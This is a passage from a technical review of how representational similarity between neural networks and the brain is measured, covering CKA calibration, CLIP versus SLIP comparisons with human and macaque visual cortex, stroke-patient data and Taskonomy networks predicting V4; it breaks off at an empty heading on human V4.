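In 2026 several groups re-examined the measurements behind the convergence hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that wide and deep networks get higher similarity scores even when there is nothing to find. Take two representations made of independent random numbers, with d units each and n inputs. Every unit of one has some small accidental correlation with every unit of the other, and CKA adds up the squares of all d² of them. For this idealised noise, linear CKA comes out at roughly

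d / (n + d).

Two unrelated 1,024-unit layers with uncorrelated units would score about 0.5 on 1,024 inputs, the number used in the original vision-language comparison. Real units are correlated, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows with width. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and a deeper network has more layers that could match well by chance.

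The remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its response to a picture of a dog lines up with the other model's response to a caption about a bridge, and recompute the score. After 200 shuffles, the analyst takes a threshold τ that unrelated representations exceed only 5 per cent of the time, and calculates

calibrated score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if that is negative.

For example, a wide pair with a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 gets 0.20. A narrow pair with a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10 gets 0.22, so the wide pair's apparent advantage disappears. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, the analyst takes the same maximum in every shuffle.

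Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision and a language model. Calibration reduced linear CKA's correlation with the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They propose the Aristotelian hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement. Calibration only removes faults in the measurement. It does not separate a language model's capability from the amount of text it was trained on, so the remaining correlation is still unmatched.

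Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether the surviving agreement is local. Among only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may include anything with wheels, because nothing closer is available. They kept the original queries but enlarged the pool of candidates to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same type kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 with the larger pool, so enlarging the pool does not by itself remove agreement. The vision-language score stayed stable when the number of neighbours was set at 1 per cent of the pool. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so by this account the agreement that Gröger and colleagues found to survive is about broad categories.

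The tendency of more capable language models to agree more with vision models has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models. On reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, a line fitted to the older models predicted how well the newer ones agreed with vision models less accurately than the newer models' average would have. The trend partly continued on two of the benchmarks closest to ordinary text prediction.

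Models trained on the same kind of data also agree more about the broad layout than about detail. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models with a form of RSA that can be restricted to close pairs of sentences. The score was about 0.53 over all pairs and about 0.10 when each sentence was compared only with its nearest neighbours, the closest 0.5 per cent of the set. Some of that drop may come from the effect of spread described above, since close pairs cover a narrow range of distances, which lowers a correlation. Wu and Khosla also constructed examples in which the score rises as the neighbourhood shrinks, so the method doesn't always produce a drop. The low score for close neighbours doesn't contradict the Aristotelian hypothesis, which is about how agreement changes as models improve, because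 that score could still be higher than it was for earlier models.

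## Captions versus images alone: CLIP, SLIP and the visual cortex

In the collection of 64 public models, every network that had learned from captions had also learned from a very large dataset. Neuroscientists who compare such models with the brain have the same difficulty separating the effect of captions from that of dataset size. Wang and colleagues (preprint 2022, published 2023) reported that CLIP predicts activity in people's high-level visual cortex better than networks trained on ImageNet do. These regions, in the lower and outer parts of the back of the brain, respond to objects, faces and bodies. The brain data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which holds scans of people looking at more than 70,000 different photographs.

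The finding revived an old debate about whether language affects how people see. If learning from sentences made CLIP more like the visual cortex, then perhaps language shapes the cortex too. This argument holds only if captions caused the better match and the match reflects an influence of language on the brain. Researchers can test whether captions were the cause by comparing matched networks. Because these comparisons can't show what shaped the brain, researchers have turned to monkeys and people with brain damage to study that question.

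### What else separates CLIP from an ImageNet network

OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million captioned images, roughly 300 times as many as ImageNet-1k contains. ImageNet photographs mostly show one main object, while CLIP's images came from the web and include crowded scenes, diagrams and printed text. CLIP also learns from a contrastive task instead of classification, which is a separate difference from its use of captions.

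An ImageNet classifier is also a poor example of a network without language, because it is trained to predict categories that people named. In *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues treat such labels as a weaker form of language than captions. They use a self-supervised network for the language-free case.

Wang and colleagues also compared a CLIP-style network with a self-supervised one trained on the same 15 million images. The CLIP-style network had a smaller advantage than the original CLIP, and what remained was mainly in the extrastriate body area and the fusiform face area, which respond most strongly to bodies and faces. Much of CLIP's original advantage therefore probably came from its larger and more varied dataset. The rest may be related to interactions between the people in the pictures, which captions often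 describe.

### Three objectives on 15 million images

The 15 million images, called YFCC15M, are photographs with accompanying text from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In 2021 Mu and colleagues used them to train the SLIP networks, a family of vision transformers in three sizes. At each size, one network learned from images alone, one from captions, and one from both. The image-only objective is SimCLR's contrastive matching of altered image copies. The captions-only objective is CLIP's. The combined objective adds the two losses:

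loss = loss(image, caption) + c × loss(copy 1, copy 2),

where the constant c sets how much the image matching counts.

| Objective | Copies of each image per step | Uses captions |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only (SimCLR) | 2 | no |
| Captions-only (CLIP) | 1 | yes |
| Combined (SLIP) | 3 | yes |

The captions-only network is of a kind that the 64-model collection lacked, since it learned from captions on a modest dataset. With the images and the architecture fixed, the family also allows two ways of measuring what captions do:

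swapping = m(captions-only) − m(image-only),

adding = m(combined) − m(image-only).

Replacing image matching with captions removes one training signal and adds another. If the two networks score the same, captions may have had no effect on the score, or they may have helped exactly as much as image matching does. Adding captions while keeping image matching avoids this ambiguity. But the combined network also trains on a second loss and a third copy of every image, so any gain might come from the extra training.

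### Brain scans and ratings give different answers

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models*, used the SLIP family to predict brain activity in the ventral visual system, which runs from early visual cortex to the high-level regions, and people's reports of how images affected them. With the architecture and images fixed, they found no evidence that captions improved the prediction of brain activity, but strong evidence that captions improved the prediction of people's reports.

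The brain result agrees with the earlier data-matched check, where the advantage shrank, but it doesn't rule out a small local effect. If captions raised the score by 0.03 in a tenth of the voxels and did nothing elsewhere, the average would rise by only 0.003. Linear fitting may also hide differences between networks. Avitan and Golan (2025) warn in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* that the best-fitting model is not always the right one. Conwell and colleagues later extended their approach to a survey of 224 models.

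In *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) used neural networks to predict beauty ratings for 900 photographs, each rated by 100 to 110 people. They used ridge regression to predict the average ratings from each layer of a network and kept the layer that predicted them best. The network's score is the share of explainable variance that this layer's predictions captured.

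Eighteen public image-only networks averaged 61 per cent. The best of them, trained on roughly a billion images, reached 74.6 per cent, and OpenAI's CLIP models reached 80.5 to 87 per cent. CLIP led the best image-only network by 6 to 12 percentage points, but the comparison was unmatched.

The difference was much smaller in the SLIP family. Replacing image matching with captions raised the score by an average of 1.0 point across the three sizes (95 per cent interval −2.7 to 4.1). Captions-only training did slightly better in the small and medium networks and slightly worse in the large one. Adding captions to image matching raised the score by 6.7 points (interval 3.7 to 9.6) and helped at all three sizes.

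These intervals come from resampling the people who gave the ratings, so they reflect variation between raters but not between networks trained from different seeds. With only one network for each objective at each of the three sizes, an unlucky run could shift the averages noticeably.

Captions might help predict beauty ratings because a description contains some of what makes a picture attractive. Conwell and colleagues tested this by generating captions automatically and predicting the ratings from a language model's representation of the text. The best combination of caption generator and language model explained about 60 per cent of the explainable variance, compared with 83 per cent for CLIP's image encoder in the same comparison. Ratings are also a more sensitive test than brain scans, which are much noisier. Averages over a hundred people are reliable enough to show differences of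 a few points.

### Electrodes in the brain

In *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks*, Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared the same family of networks with recordings from inside the brain. Seven patients with epilepsy, aged 4 to 19, watched feature films while implanted electrodes recorded from 1,090 sites. For each event in a film, either the start of a spoken word or a cut between scenes, the researchers paired a frame with a sentence. They used the networks' responses to predict activity at every site in 161 overlapping time windows around each event.

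The matched test compared the image encoders of the combined and image-only networks. The combined network predicted activity better at 218 sites around word onsets, at 73 sites around scene cuts, and at 28 sites in both cases. At those sites, the average gain in correlation was 0.046 for word onsets and 0.024 for scene cuts. Both encoders received only the film frame, so the gain at word onsets did not come from access to the dialogue.

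The abstract gives a different figure, an average of 141 sites, or 12.94 per cent. That equals the mean of four counts, 218 and 73 from the matched pair and 213 and 60 from a test that pooled many public models, so it is not a result of the matched comparison alone. At sites that passed the unmatched test, multimodal models led by about 0.08 for both kinds of event, nearly twice the matched gain for words and more than three times the matched gain for scene cuts. Because the two tests selected different sites, the difference between these gains only roughly indicates how much the confounds contributed.

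The results don't directly contradict the null result for the ventral visual system. The largest cluster of sites was around the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Earlier work has linked that area to combining sight and language, so captions might improve predictions there but have little effect on predictions of visual cortex.

The two studies also summarised their data differently. A count of the sites where the combined network scores higher leaves out the sites where the image-only network scores higher. If captions raised the score at 200 sites and lowered it by the same amount at another 200, the test would count 200 successes even though the average effect was zero.

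The count is probably also inflated by the statistical test. The researchers resampled the time windows to decide whether one network was reliably better at a site. Each window lasts 200 milliseconds and starts 25 milliseconds after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share seven-eighths of their data. Treating them as separate observations understates the uncertainty. A site also passed automatically if the combined network was the only one with at least ten usable windows.

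### Does the combined objective add training signal?

The clearest gains, for beauty ratings and for the electrode recordings, both come from comparing the combined network with the image-only one. The beauty scores allow a rough test of whether captions deserve the credit. Adding captions to image matching gained 6.7 points. Adding image matching to captions gained

6.7 − 1.0 = 5.7 points.

Adding captions and adding image matching produced nearly equal gains. This suggests that two objectives are better than one, whichever is added. If captions supplied something that images could not, adding them should have helped more.

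The combined network also classifies images better. On ImageNet, it was 8.1 percentage points more accurate than the image-only network when a linear classifier was trained on each network's features, and 5.2 points more accurate than the captions-only network at naming categories without further training. It may predict ratings better simply because it has learned more about images in general.

Captions presumably still have to fit the pictures. Pairing each photograph with a random caption would add a loss but teach the image encoder nothing useful about the photograph. But another informative objective might have done just as well as captions. One could test this directly by training a fourth network on the same images with SimCLR plus a second image-only task, such as filling in hidden patches, and giving it three copies of each image. If that network also gained about 6.7 points, captions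 would have no special role in predicting beauty.

Subramaniam and colleagues considered a related explanation, that their multimodal networks were simply better at vision or at language. On average, the multimodal networks were worse at both. They classified scenes correctly 54.3 per cent of the time, against 74.2 per cent for the single-modality networks, and predicted the next word less well. But these averages cover many unmatched models, so they don't rule out the explanation for the SLIP pair, where the combined network is the stronger ImageNet classifier.

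### Macaques

Macaques see much as people do but have no language. *Monkey See, Model Knew*, a 2025 preprint by Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, uses this to test whether we can infer that language influences the brain when a language-trained network predicts brain activity well. If such a network predicts a macaque's visual cortex well, this cannot be because language shaped the animal's brain.

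The researchers compared scans from four people with electrode recordings from six macaques, all of whom had looked at the same 1,000 photographs. The models were 13 image-only networks, 10 image-text networks and 16 language models. The language models received human-written captions instead of images, and the researchers averaged each model's representations of five captions per photograph. The scores below are averages for each group of models.

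| Recording | Image-only | Image-text | Language-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque, high-level visual cortex | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Human, early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque, early visual cortex (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

Language models predicted high-level cortex well and early cortex poorly in both humans and macaques. The models that best predicted high-level cortex in humans also tended to do so in macaques. This is probably because captions and photographs reflect the same visual world, which is the idea behind the convergence hypothesis.

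The three groups of models are not matched on training data. But the same networks face both species, so anything peculiar to a network's training data should largely cancel when the gap between groups is compared across species. For image-text against image-only networks, that calculation gives

(0.365 − 0.365) − (0.415 − 0.441) = 0.026.

A positive number means that image-text networks do relatively better on the human brain, as expected if language had shaped it. However, the 95 per cent intervals around the individual scores extend 0.03 to 0.08 on either side, so 0.026 is too small to interpret. The same calculation for language-only against image-only networks gives 0.070, which is larger, but the two species were also recorded differently. The macaque scores cover the first 150 milliseconds after a picture appears, while the human brain scans cover seconds of activity and may include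 later feedback from other regions. The macaques had also seen far fewer kinds of natural scene than the people had.

Conwell and colleagues then looked at the part of the human response that the macaque recordings could not predict. They divided up the total variance in human high-level cortex explained by the macaque data, the best image-only model and the best language model. The macaque data shared 67 per cent of this explained variance with at least one of the models. The image model alone accounted for 18.4 per cent and the language model alone for 14.6 per cent. The distinctively human part of the response is therefore no more linguistic than visual, at least as far as these two models can capture it.

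This undermines the argument that language must have shaped the visual cortex because language-trained networks predict it, but leaves open whether language has a smaller influence in people. The language model's own share was highest towards the front and side of the visual areas, especially in the extrastriate body area, where part of CLIP's advantage also remained in the comparison with matched data.

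### Stroke patients

Chen and colleagues looked for such an influence by asking whether damage to the connection between visual and language areas changes which network fits the visual cortex. They started with healthy people and three networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50: CLIP, the self-supervised network MoCo, and a classifier trained on category labels. The networks' training data were not matched.

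Their measure is a partial correlation between tables of dissimilarities, a form of RSA. With one competing network it is

r(C, B | M) = (r_CB − r_CM r_MB) / √((1 − r_CM²)(1 − r_MB²)),

where C, M and B are the tables for CLIP, MoCo and the brain. The result is positive when CLIP's table accounts for something in the brain's table that MoCo's does not. For CLIP, the researchers controlled for both of the other networks.

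CLIP's partial correlation with the brain can be positive even when MoCo fits the brain better. Suppose CLIP's table correlates at 0.15 with the brain's, MoCo's at 0.20, and the two networks' tables at 0.50 with each other. MoCo is the better match, but CLIP's partial correlation, controlling for MoCo, is about 0.06. The partial correlation therefore measures something different from the contrasts used with the SLIP networks, and the two can disagree without either being wrong.

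CLIP had a positive partial correlation somewhere in high-level visual cortex in all four sets of scans. One set came from deaf people who named pictures in sign language, and their results resembled those of hearing people who named the same pictures aloud. In the three sets with more than a few participants, the effect was stronger in the left hemisphere, where most people's language areas lie.

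The researchers then scanned 33 stroke patients as they looked at grey pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables and judged whether each is typically red. A second type of scan measured how well the nerve fibres between visual cortex and six language areas had survived. One of the six, the left angular gyrus, gave a significant result. Patients with healthier fibres to this area had visual activity that matched CLIP more closely (standardised coefficient 0.38) and MoCo less closely (−0.58). The connection to the right angular gyrus showed no such relation.

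The design has an advantage over comparing networks alone. It compares every patient's brain with the same copies of CLIP and MoCo, so the size of CLIP's dataset can't by itself explain why CLIP fits some patients better than others. Dataset size could still matter indirectly. If CLIP learned to group foods by meaning because it was trained on 400 million images, and damage to these fibres weakens such groupings in the brain, the same correlation would appear even if captions played no part.

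To address this, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with CLIP and SimCLR networks trained on YFCC15M. In the patients, the relation with the left angular gyrus remained, with a correlation of 0.34. The correlation for the right angular gyrus was 0.18 and not significant. With 33 patients, the difference between the two is too small to establish that the left side matters more. In healthy people the evidence weakened. The matched CLIP network had a distinct effect in two of the four sets of scans, and the effect was not consistently stronger in the left hemisphere. Chen and colleagues point out that training on the smaller dataset handicaps CLIP. They report that it classified ImageNet images with 40.4 per cent accuracy without further training, compared with 76.2 per cent for OpenAI's version.

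The patient result also needs replication for statistical reasons. The study tested six connections, and the significant one had an uncorrected p-value of 0.020. Multiplying by six, the simplest correction, gives 0.12. Each table of dissimilarities is also small, since fourteen pictures make only 91 pairs. The paper describes the test as causal, but the data are observational because the strokes weren't randomly assigned. The analysis adjusts for the total amount of damage, but patients with damage to this pathway may differ from the others in other ways.

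If the relation is genuine, it involves a different kind of influence from the one captions have on CLIP. Captions change the weights of CLIP's image encoder only during training. Language had decades to shape the patients' visual cortex before the stroke, yet the match to CLIP varied with the current state of the connection. Chen and colleagues suggest that language areas may affect visual activity while a person is looking, or that the visual cortex reorganises in the months after losing the connection. Neither process has a counterpart in CLIP's trained image encoder, which receives no text and no longer learns.

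### Two billion images

The SLIP networks are small compared with recent vision models, and the effect of captions might change with scale. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained image-only and image-text networks with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 billion parameters on the same two billion web images. The image-text networks used CLIP's objective, and the image-only networks used DINOv2, a self-supervised method that trains a network to give matching outputs for different views of an image.

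They tested the networks mainly on visual question answering, in which a system answers written questions about pictures. Each trained image encoder stayed fixed while the researchers connected it to the same language model, Llama-3 8B, and trained the connection and then the language model with the same data and settings. The benchmark has four categories with equal weight. These are the scores at 2 billion parameters, with two extra image-only networks that saw only selected images:

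| Category | CLIP, all images | Image-only, all images | Image-only, images containing text | Image-only, charts and documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 72.2 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 70.7 |
| Knowledge | 48.8 | 47.1 | 51.7 | 47.3 |
| Vision-centred | 55.0 | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.2 |
| Reading text and charts | 36.1 | 26.8 | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| Average | 53.0 | 50.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 |

With all images, CLIP led by 2.2 points on average. The whole lead came from reading text and charts, where CLIP was 9.3 points ahead, adding 2.3 points to the average. Over the other three categories, the two networks were practically level.

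Selecting images that contained text removed even that advantage. Charts and documents made up 1.3 per cent of the collection, or about 26 million images. A network that trained about 77 times on each of them read text and charts better than CLIP did. This comparison is no longer matched, because CLIP trained on the full collection and might have improved with the same selection, but it shows that captions are not necessary for this level of performance.

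The image-only networks had no captions as targets, but language still influenced which images they were trained on. A vision-language model picked out the images with text or charts. The full collection's makers also selected images by matching captions against a long list of words.

The effect of the training objective depended on network size. CLIP's scores largely stopped improving after 3 billion parameters, while the image-only networks kept improving and could exceed CLIP's average from 5 billion parameters. At 7 billion parameters, the image-only networks had the higher average for every number of training images that Fan and colleagues tried. A researcher who compared only the 2-billion-parameter networks would therefore conclude that captions help, but would conclude the opposite from the 7-billion-parameter networks alone.

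Image-only networks trained on web images improved as they grew from 1 to 3 billion parameters, but those trained on ImageNet-1k did not. Earlier comparisons on ImageNet could therefore have made image-only learning look more limited than it is. Among the image-only networks, those that learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images read text better than the DINOv2 networks at every size tested, but did worse in the other categories.

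The two objectives were closely but not completely matched. Fan and colleagues used each method's standard recipe and kept it unchanged across sizes, which prevents tuning from favouring one size over another. But if CLIP's recipe suits smaller networks better, its scores would level off at larger sizes for that reason. DINOv2 also processes several crops of each image, so the two methods use different amounts of computation even when they train on the same number of images.

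These experiments make it risky to extend the SLIP results to larger networks, although they did not measure brain activity, and a network can become better at answering questions without becoming a better model of the visual cortex. Weers, Shankar and colleagues (2023) raise a similar concern about combined objectives in *Masked Autoencoding Does Not Help Natural Language Supervision at Scale*. They point out that methods like SLIP succeeded when trained on fewer than 20 million examples, and report that adding image reconstruction to CLIP's training does not help at scale. If the same is true of SLIP's image matching, the combined network's advantage over captions alone would fade with more data. Its advantage over images alone could also fade if larger image-only networks learn from the pictures what captions had supplied.

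## Twenty-three tasks on one image set: the Taskonomy networks

The SLIP family covers only three objectives, so neuroscientists who want to compare many more on one set of images often use networks that computer-vision researchers built for a different purpose. In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) studied which visual tasks make it easier for a network to learn which others. They gathered about 4 million images of rooms in about 600 buildings, gave every image a label for each of 26 tasks, and trained a separate network for each task. They found, for example, that a network trained to judge the slant of surfaces adapts to judging depth better than a network trained to judge depth adapts to judging slant.

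### One encoder, many decoders

Each Taskonomy network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is a slightly modified ResNet-50 that compresses the image into a 16 × 16 grid with eight numbers at each position. The decoder turns that grid into the task's output, which may be an image, such as a depth map, or a few numbers, such as how far the camera moved between two views. All the encoders have the same design, and all the networks share the same training images, learning rate and batch size.

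Zamir and colleagues clustered the tasks by how useful each encoder was for learning other tasks. This gave four groups, whose labels come from different places:

| Group | Examples | Main source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2D | edges, 2D keypoints, filling in missing regions | the image itself |
| 3D | depth, surface slant, 3D keypoints | a three-dimensional model of the building |
| Geometric | camera movement, room layout, vanishing points | a three-dimensional model of the building |
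| Semantic | object classification, scene classification, semantic segmentation | networks trained on other photographs |

Keypoints are spots that a program could find again in another view of the same scene. Semantic segmentation means marking which pixels belong to which kind of object.

### Predicting neurons in V1 and V4

In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024), Cadena, Willeke and colleagues used 23 of these networks to study macaque V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and V4, a middle stage on the way to inferior temporal cortex. Networks trained to classify objects predict V4 activity well, and researchers have taken this as evidence that V4 serves object recognition. Cadena and colleagues wanted to know whether networks trained on other tasks would predict it equally well.

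Two macaques looked at greyscale ImageNet photographs for 120 milliseconds each while a probe recorded the spikes of individual neurons. Most photographs appeared once, but 75 appeared at least 40 times and served as the test set. The researchers dropped neurons that responded too inconsistently to repeated photographs, which left 342 neurons in V1 and 202 in V4.

They kept each network's weights fixed and fitted only a small readout from the network to each neuron. The readout finds one location in the image and takes a weighted sum of the layer's features there:

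predicted response = f( Σₖ wₖ Φₖ(x, y) + b ).

Φₖ(x, y) is the activation of feature k at location (x, y), and f keeps the prediction positive. Fitting adjusts the location, the weights wₖ and the constant b to minimize a loss suited to spike counts plus a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Restricting the readout to one location prevents it from doing visual processing of its own. Some neurons in V1, for example, respond to an edge regardless of its exact position. A readout that could add up edge detectors from several locations would reproduce this behaviour, making it seem that the network had learned it even if it had not.

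The researchers fitted readouts to five layers of every network and ran the photographs through it at up to five resolutions. Resolution matters because a layer that computes the right features at the wrong size will predict a neuron poorly. For each task and brain area, they chose the layer, resolution and penalty that worked best on separate validation images. The final score is the correlation between predicted and average recorded responses to the 75 test photographs, averaged over neurons.

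In V4, the networks trained on scene classification and object classification scored highest, at 0.412 and 0.409. Three networks trained on 3D tasks came next: 3D keypoints, surface slant and 2.5D segmentation, which divides a scene into regions by colour and depth. Their gain over an untrained network was 81 per cent of the scene-classification network's gain. The semantic segmentation network scored only 0.374, and the networks trained on 2D edges and 2D keypoints did no better than the untrained one.

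The choice of task matters much less for predicting V1 than for predicting V4. In V1, the leading tasks came from three different groups and had almost the same scores, with semantic segmentation at 0.690, depth at 0.690 and 2D segmentation at 0.689. Even the weakest group's median score was more than 74 per cent of the way from the untrained network's score to the best group's median. In V4, the median of the weakest group, the 2D tasks, was only 16 per cent of the way.

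The best Taskonomy network explained only 12.5 per cent of the explainable variance in V4, compared with 49.6 per cent in V1. Cadena and colleagues suggest that part of the shortfall comes from showing the pictures without pauses, because a V4 neuron's response may partly reflect the previous picture, which the networks don't receive. This would affect every task's score, so it doesn't by itself favour classification.

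### Combining two networks

If V4 serves several purposes, networks trained on different tasks would each predict part of its activity. To test this, Cadena and colleagues combined the features of two networks and fitted one readout to both. They started from the weights of the readouts they had already fitted to each network separately, because fitting the combined readout from scratch gave worse results.

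Every pair of networks trained on different tasks predicted the neurons' responses better than either network alone. The average gain over the better network was 3.9 per cent in V4 and 2.2 per cent in V1. A larger readout could produce such a gain just by being more flexible, so the researchers also paired each network with an untrained one and with a copy of itself. Both controls scored lower than the pairs trained on different tasks, so the gain depends on features that the second network learned.

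These controls do not include a pair of networks trained on the same task from different seeds. A copy adds no new features and an untrained network adds poor ones, but a second scene classifier would add good features that differ somewhat from those of the first. If pairing two scene classifiers also produced a gain of about 4 per cent, the gain from pairing networks trained on different tasks would not show that V4 serves two tasks.

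The best pairs in V4 were almost level:

| Pair | V4 score |
|---|---|
| Scene classification + 2D segmentation | 0.433 |
| Scene classification + object classification | 0.432 |
| Scene classification + camera movement | 0.432 |
| Object classification + 2D segmentation | 0.432 |
| Scene classification + filling in missing regions | 0.431 |
| Scene classification + 3D keypoints | 0.431 |

Cadena and colleagues emphasise that the two classification networks together perform as well as any other pair. Adding a third network to these two raised the score by only 0.4 per cent on average and 1.1 per cent at most. They conclude that training on semantic tasks can produce most of the features that made the other tasks useful.

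The table also supports another reading, that a third network may add little to any good pair. Every pair in the table includes a classification network, but the choice of the other network hardly matters, and five of the six pairs include a non-semantic task. Adding object classification to scene classification and 2D segmentation would test this reading. If the gain were again about 0.4 per cent, the small gains from a third network would be little evidence about semantic tasks in particular.

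### What changes along with the task

Cadena and colleagues write that, because the networks share images and architecture, any differences between their representations are "thus caused by the training objective". This is true only if "objective" includes several things besides what each network was trained to predict.

One of these is the decoder, which has 15 convolutional layers for tasks whose answer is a picture and two or three ordinary layers for tasks with short answers. For the picture tasks, training also adds a small second loss that rewards realistic-looking output. The brain comparison uses only the encoder, so it leaves out anything the decoder learned.

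The paper uses this to explain the low V4 score of semantic segmentation. The decoder receives only the encoder's final output, so the encoder must preserve the exact outlines of objects throughout. V4 neurons tolerate some shift in an object's position, so a representation that keeps exact outlines matches them poorly. Some V4-like processing may also take place in the decoder.

If this explanation is right, the V4 score depends on the form of a task's answer as well as its meaning, so it is useful to compare tasks with the same form of answer. Among tasks that produce a picture, semantic segmentation did worse than 3D keypoints, surface slant and 2.5D segmentation, so semantic content gave no advantage. Among tasks with short answers, the two classification networks did better than those trained on room layout or vanishing points. The evidence for a semantic V4 therefore comes from classification,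 not from semantic tasks in general.

Equal training settings also don't ensure that networks learn their tasks equally well. Zamir and colleagues compared each network with a baseline, the best guess from the label statistics alone. The surface-slant network beat this baseline on 99.4 per cent of test images. The network for one version of the camera-movement task beat it on only 60.2 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no advantage. A low brain score for that network may therefore reflect how little it learned about camera movement, rather than the irrelevance of camera movement to V4. The room-layout and vanishing-point networks beat the baseline on more than 99 per cent of images, so poor learning is a less likely explanation for their lower V4 scores.

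Each task also has only one trained network. Cadena and colleagues repeated each fit with five seeds, but the seeds changed only the readout, not the Taskonomy network. The standard errors, 0.0013 for scene classification and 0.0010 for object classification, therefore exclude variation from retraining the networks. Even without that variation, the difference of 0.0028 between the two tasks is too small to rank them.

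The authors acknowledge this limit, but argue that early and middle layers, which predict V1 and V4 best, vary less between seeds than late layers do, and that having several tasks in each group serves as an implicit control. However, the semantic group has only three networks, one of which did poorly in V4. The tests that compare groups also treat neurons as the independent observations, so they can show that these particular semantic networks predict V4 neurons better, but not how newly trained networks would perform.

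### Labels from other photographs

The semantic labels raise a more serious problem for the claim that training data are matched, because they came from networks trained on other image collections. Zamir and colleagues report in their supplement that they labelled objects in their millions of indoor images with a network trained on ImageNet, rather than by hand, using its output for the 100 object categories that occur in their buildings. Scene labels came from a network trained on the Places collection, and segmentation labels from one trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects.

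This technique, knowledge distillation, trains a "student" network to reproduce the output of a "teacher". The output is often a soft label, a number for every category instead of a single answer. For a picture of a stool, the teacher might assign 0.6 to one kind of seat, 0.3 to another and almost nothing to "refrigerator". These numbers reflect similarities between categories that the teacher learned from more than a million other photographs. The student's weights therefore depend on those photographs, even though they are not in its own training data.

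In the notation R = F(D, A, O, H, s), the training images D are the same for all 23 networks. But for the semantic tasks, the objective O was built from a second dataset. The edge-detection labels come from an algorithm applied to the same indoor images, so that objective uses no other photographs.

Research on dataset distillation shows that soft labels can carry a lot of information. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) splits a teacher's training set in two, trains a student on the teacher's soft labels for one part, and tests it on the other. It finds that the labels can leak information the teacher learned about examples the student never saw. The Taskonomy case is less direct because the teachers were not trained on the indoor images, but their soft labels still transmit what they learned from other data.

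The outside data could well affect the V4 result, because the macaques viewed ImageNet photographs. The object-classification network had learned to imitate a network trained on ImageNet, while the depth and edge networks had no such link to the test pictures.

Two results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Semantic segmentation also used labels from an outside network, but it did poorly in V4. Scene classification, whose teacher trained on Places, did at least as well as object classification, so a network can do well without a link to ImageNet. But the two classification networks, which did best, both drew on large and varied photograph collections.

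A new network could separate the two influences if it trained on the same indoor images with targets from a self-supervised network trained on ImageNet. If the new network also scored about 0.41 in V4, the outside photographs would be enough to explain the advantage. If it scored much lower, the categories would explain more of it. Alternatively, people could label the indoor images directly, which would keep the categories but remove the outside photographs.

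### ImageNet networks and the missing interaction test

Cadena and colleagues also tested seven networks trained on ImageNet, with different architectures and training methods. In V4, all seven beat the best Taskonomy network, including AlexNet, a 2012 design with only five convolutional layers. The highest score, 0.479, came from a ResNet-50 trained to give stable answers under tiny changes to the image. That is 0.067 above the network trained on scene classification with the indoor images, which leads the semantic segmentation network by 0.038.

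The results in V1 were more mixed. AlexNet and CORnet-S, both trained on ImageNet, scored about the same as the best Taskonomy networks, but the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 did better than its Taskonomy counterparts. The best score was 0.720, compared with 0.690 for the best Taskonomy network.

These comparisons are unmatched because the networks differ in images, labels and training recipe. The number of training images is also uncertain. Cadena and colleagues describe the Taskonomy training set as 120,000 images, the number Zamir and colleagues used in their own experiments. But Zamir and colleagues say they trained the networks they released publicly on the full dataset, which is larger than ImageNet-1k. If Cadena and colleagues used those networks, a shortage of images can't explain the lower scores, and the narrow range of indoor scenes is a more likely cause.

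The authors argue that indoor training handicaps all 23 networks in the same way when they predict responses to ImageNet photographs. Since nobody has labelled ImageNet for all these tasks, the authors assume that the effect of the objective does not depend on the kind of image. If so, subtracting one task's score from another's cancels the handicap.

Training on indoor images probably doesn't handicap every task equally. An edge detector can learn much the same thing from kitchens as from photographs of animals, but an object classifier trained indoors learns roughly 100 categories instead of 1,000, and none of them is an animal. Moving all the tasks to ImageNet would probably help object classification more than edge detection, in which case the indoor comparison understates object classification's lead. But the outside labels may already have removed part of the classifiers' handicap,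 which would inflate their lead over the other tasks.

One ImageNet result also complicates the semantic interpretation. The self-supervised network SimCLR predicted V4 about as well as a ResNet-50 trained on labels. Cadena and colleagues note that SimCLR's training encourages some of the same tolerance to image changes that object recognition requires. Taskonomy has no contrastive task, so its networks can't show whether SimCLR would also have matched the classifiers on indoor images.

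The ranking of tasks may also depend on the architecture. The authors expect that a much shallower network would do worse on semantic tasks, which need many steps of processing. A deep network without ResNet's shortcut connections might instead do worse on 2D tasks, because the shortcuts help carry fine detail to the last layers.

### A different answer for human V4

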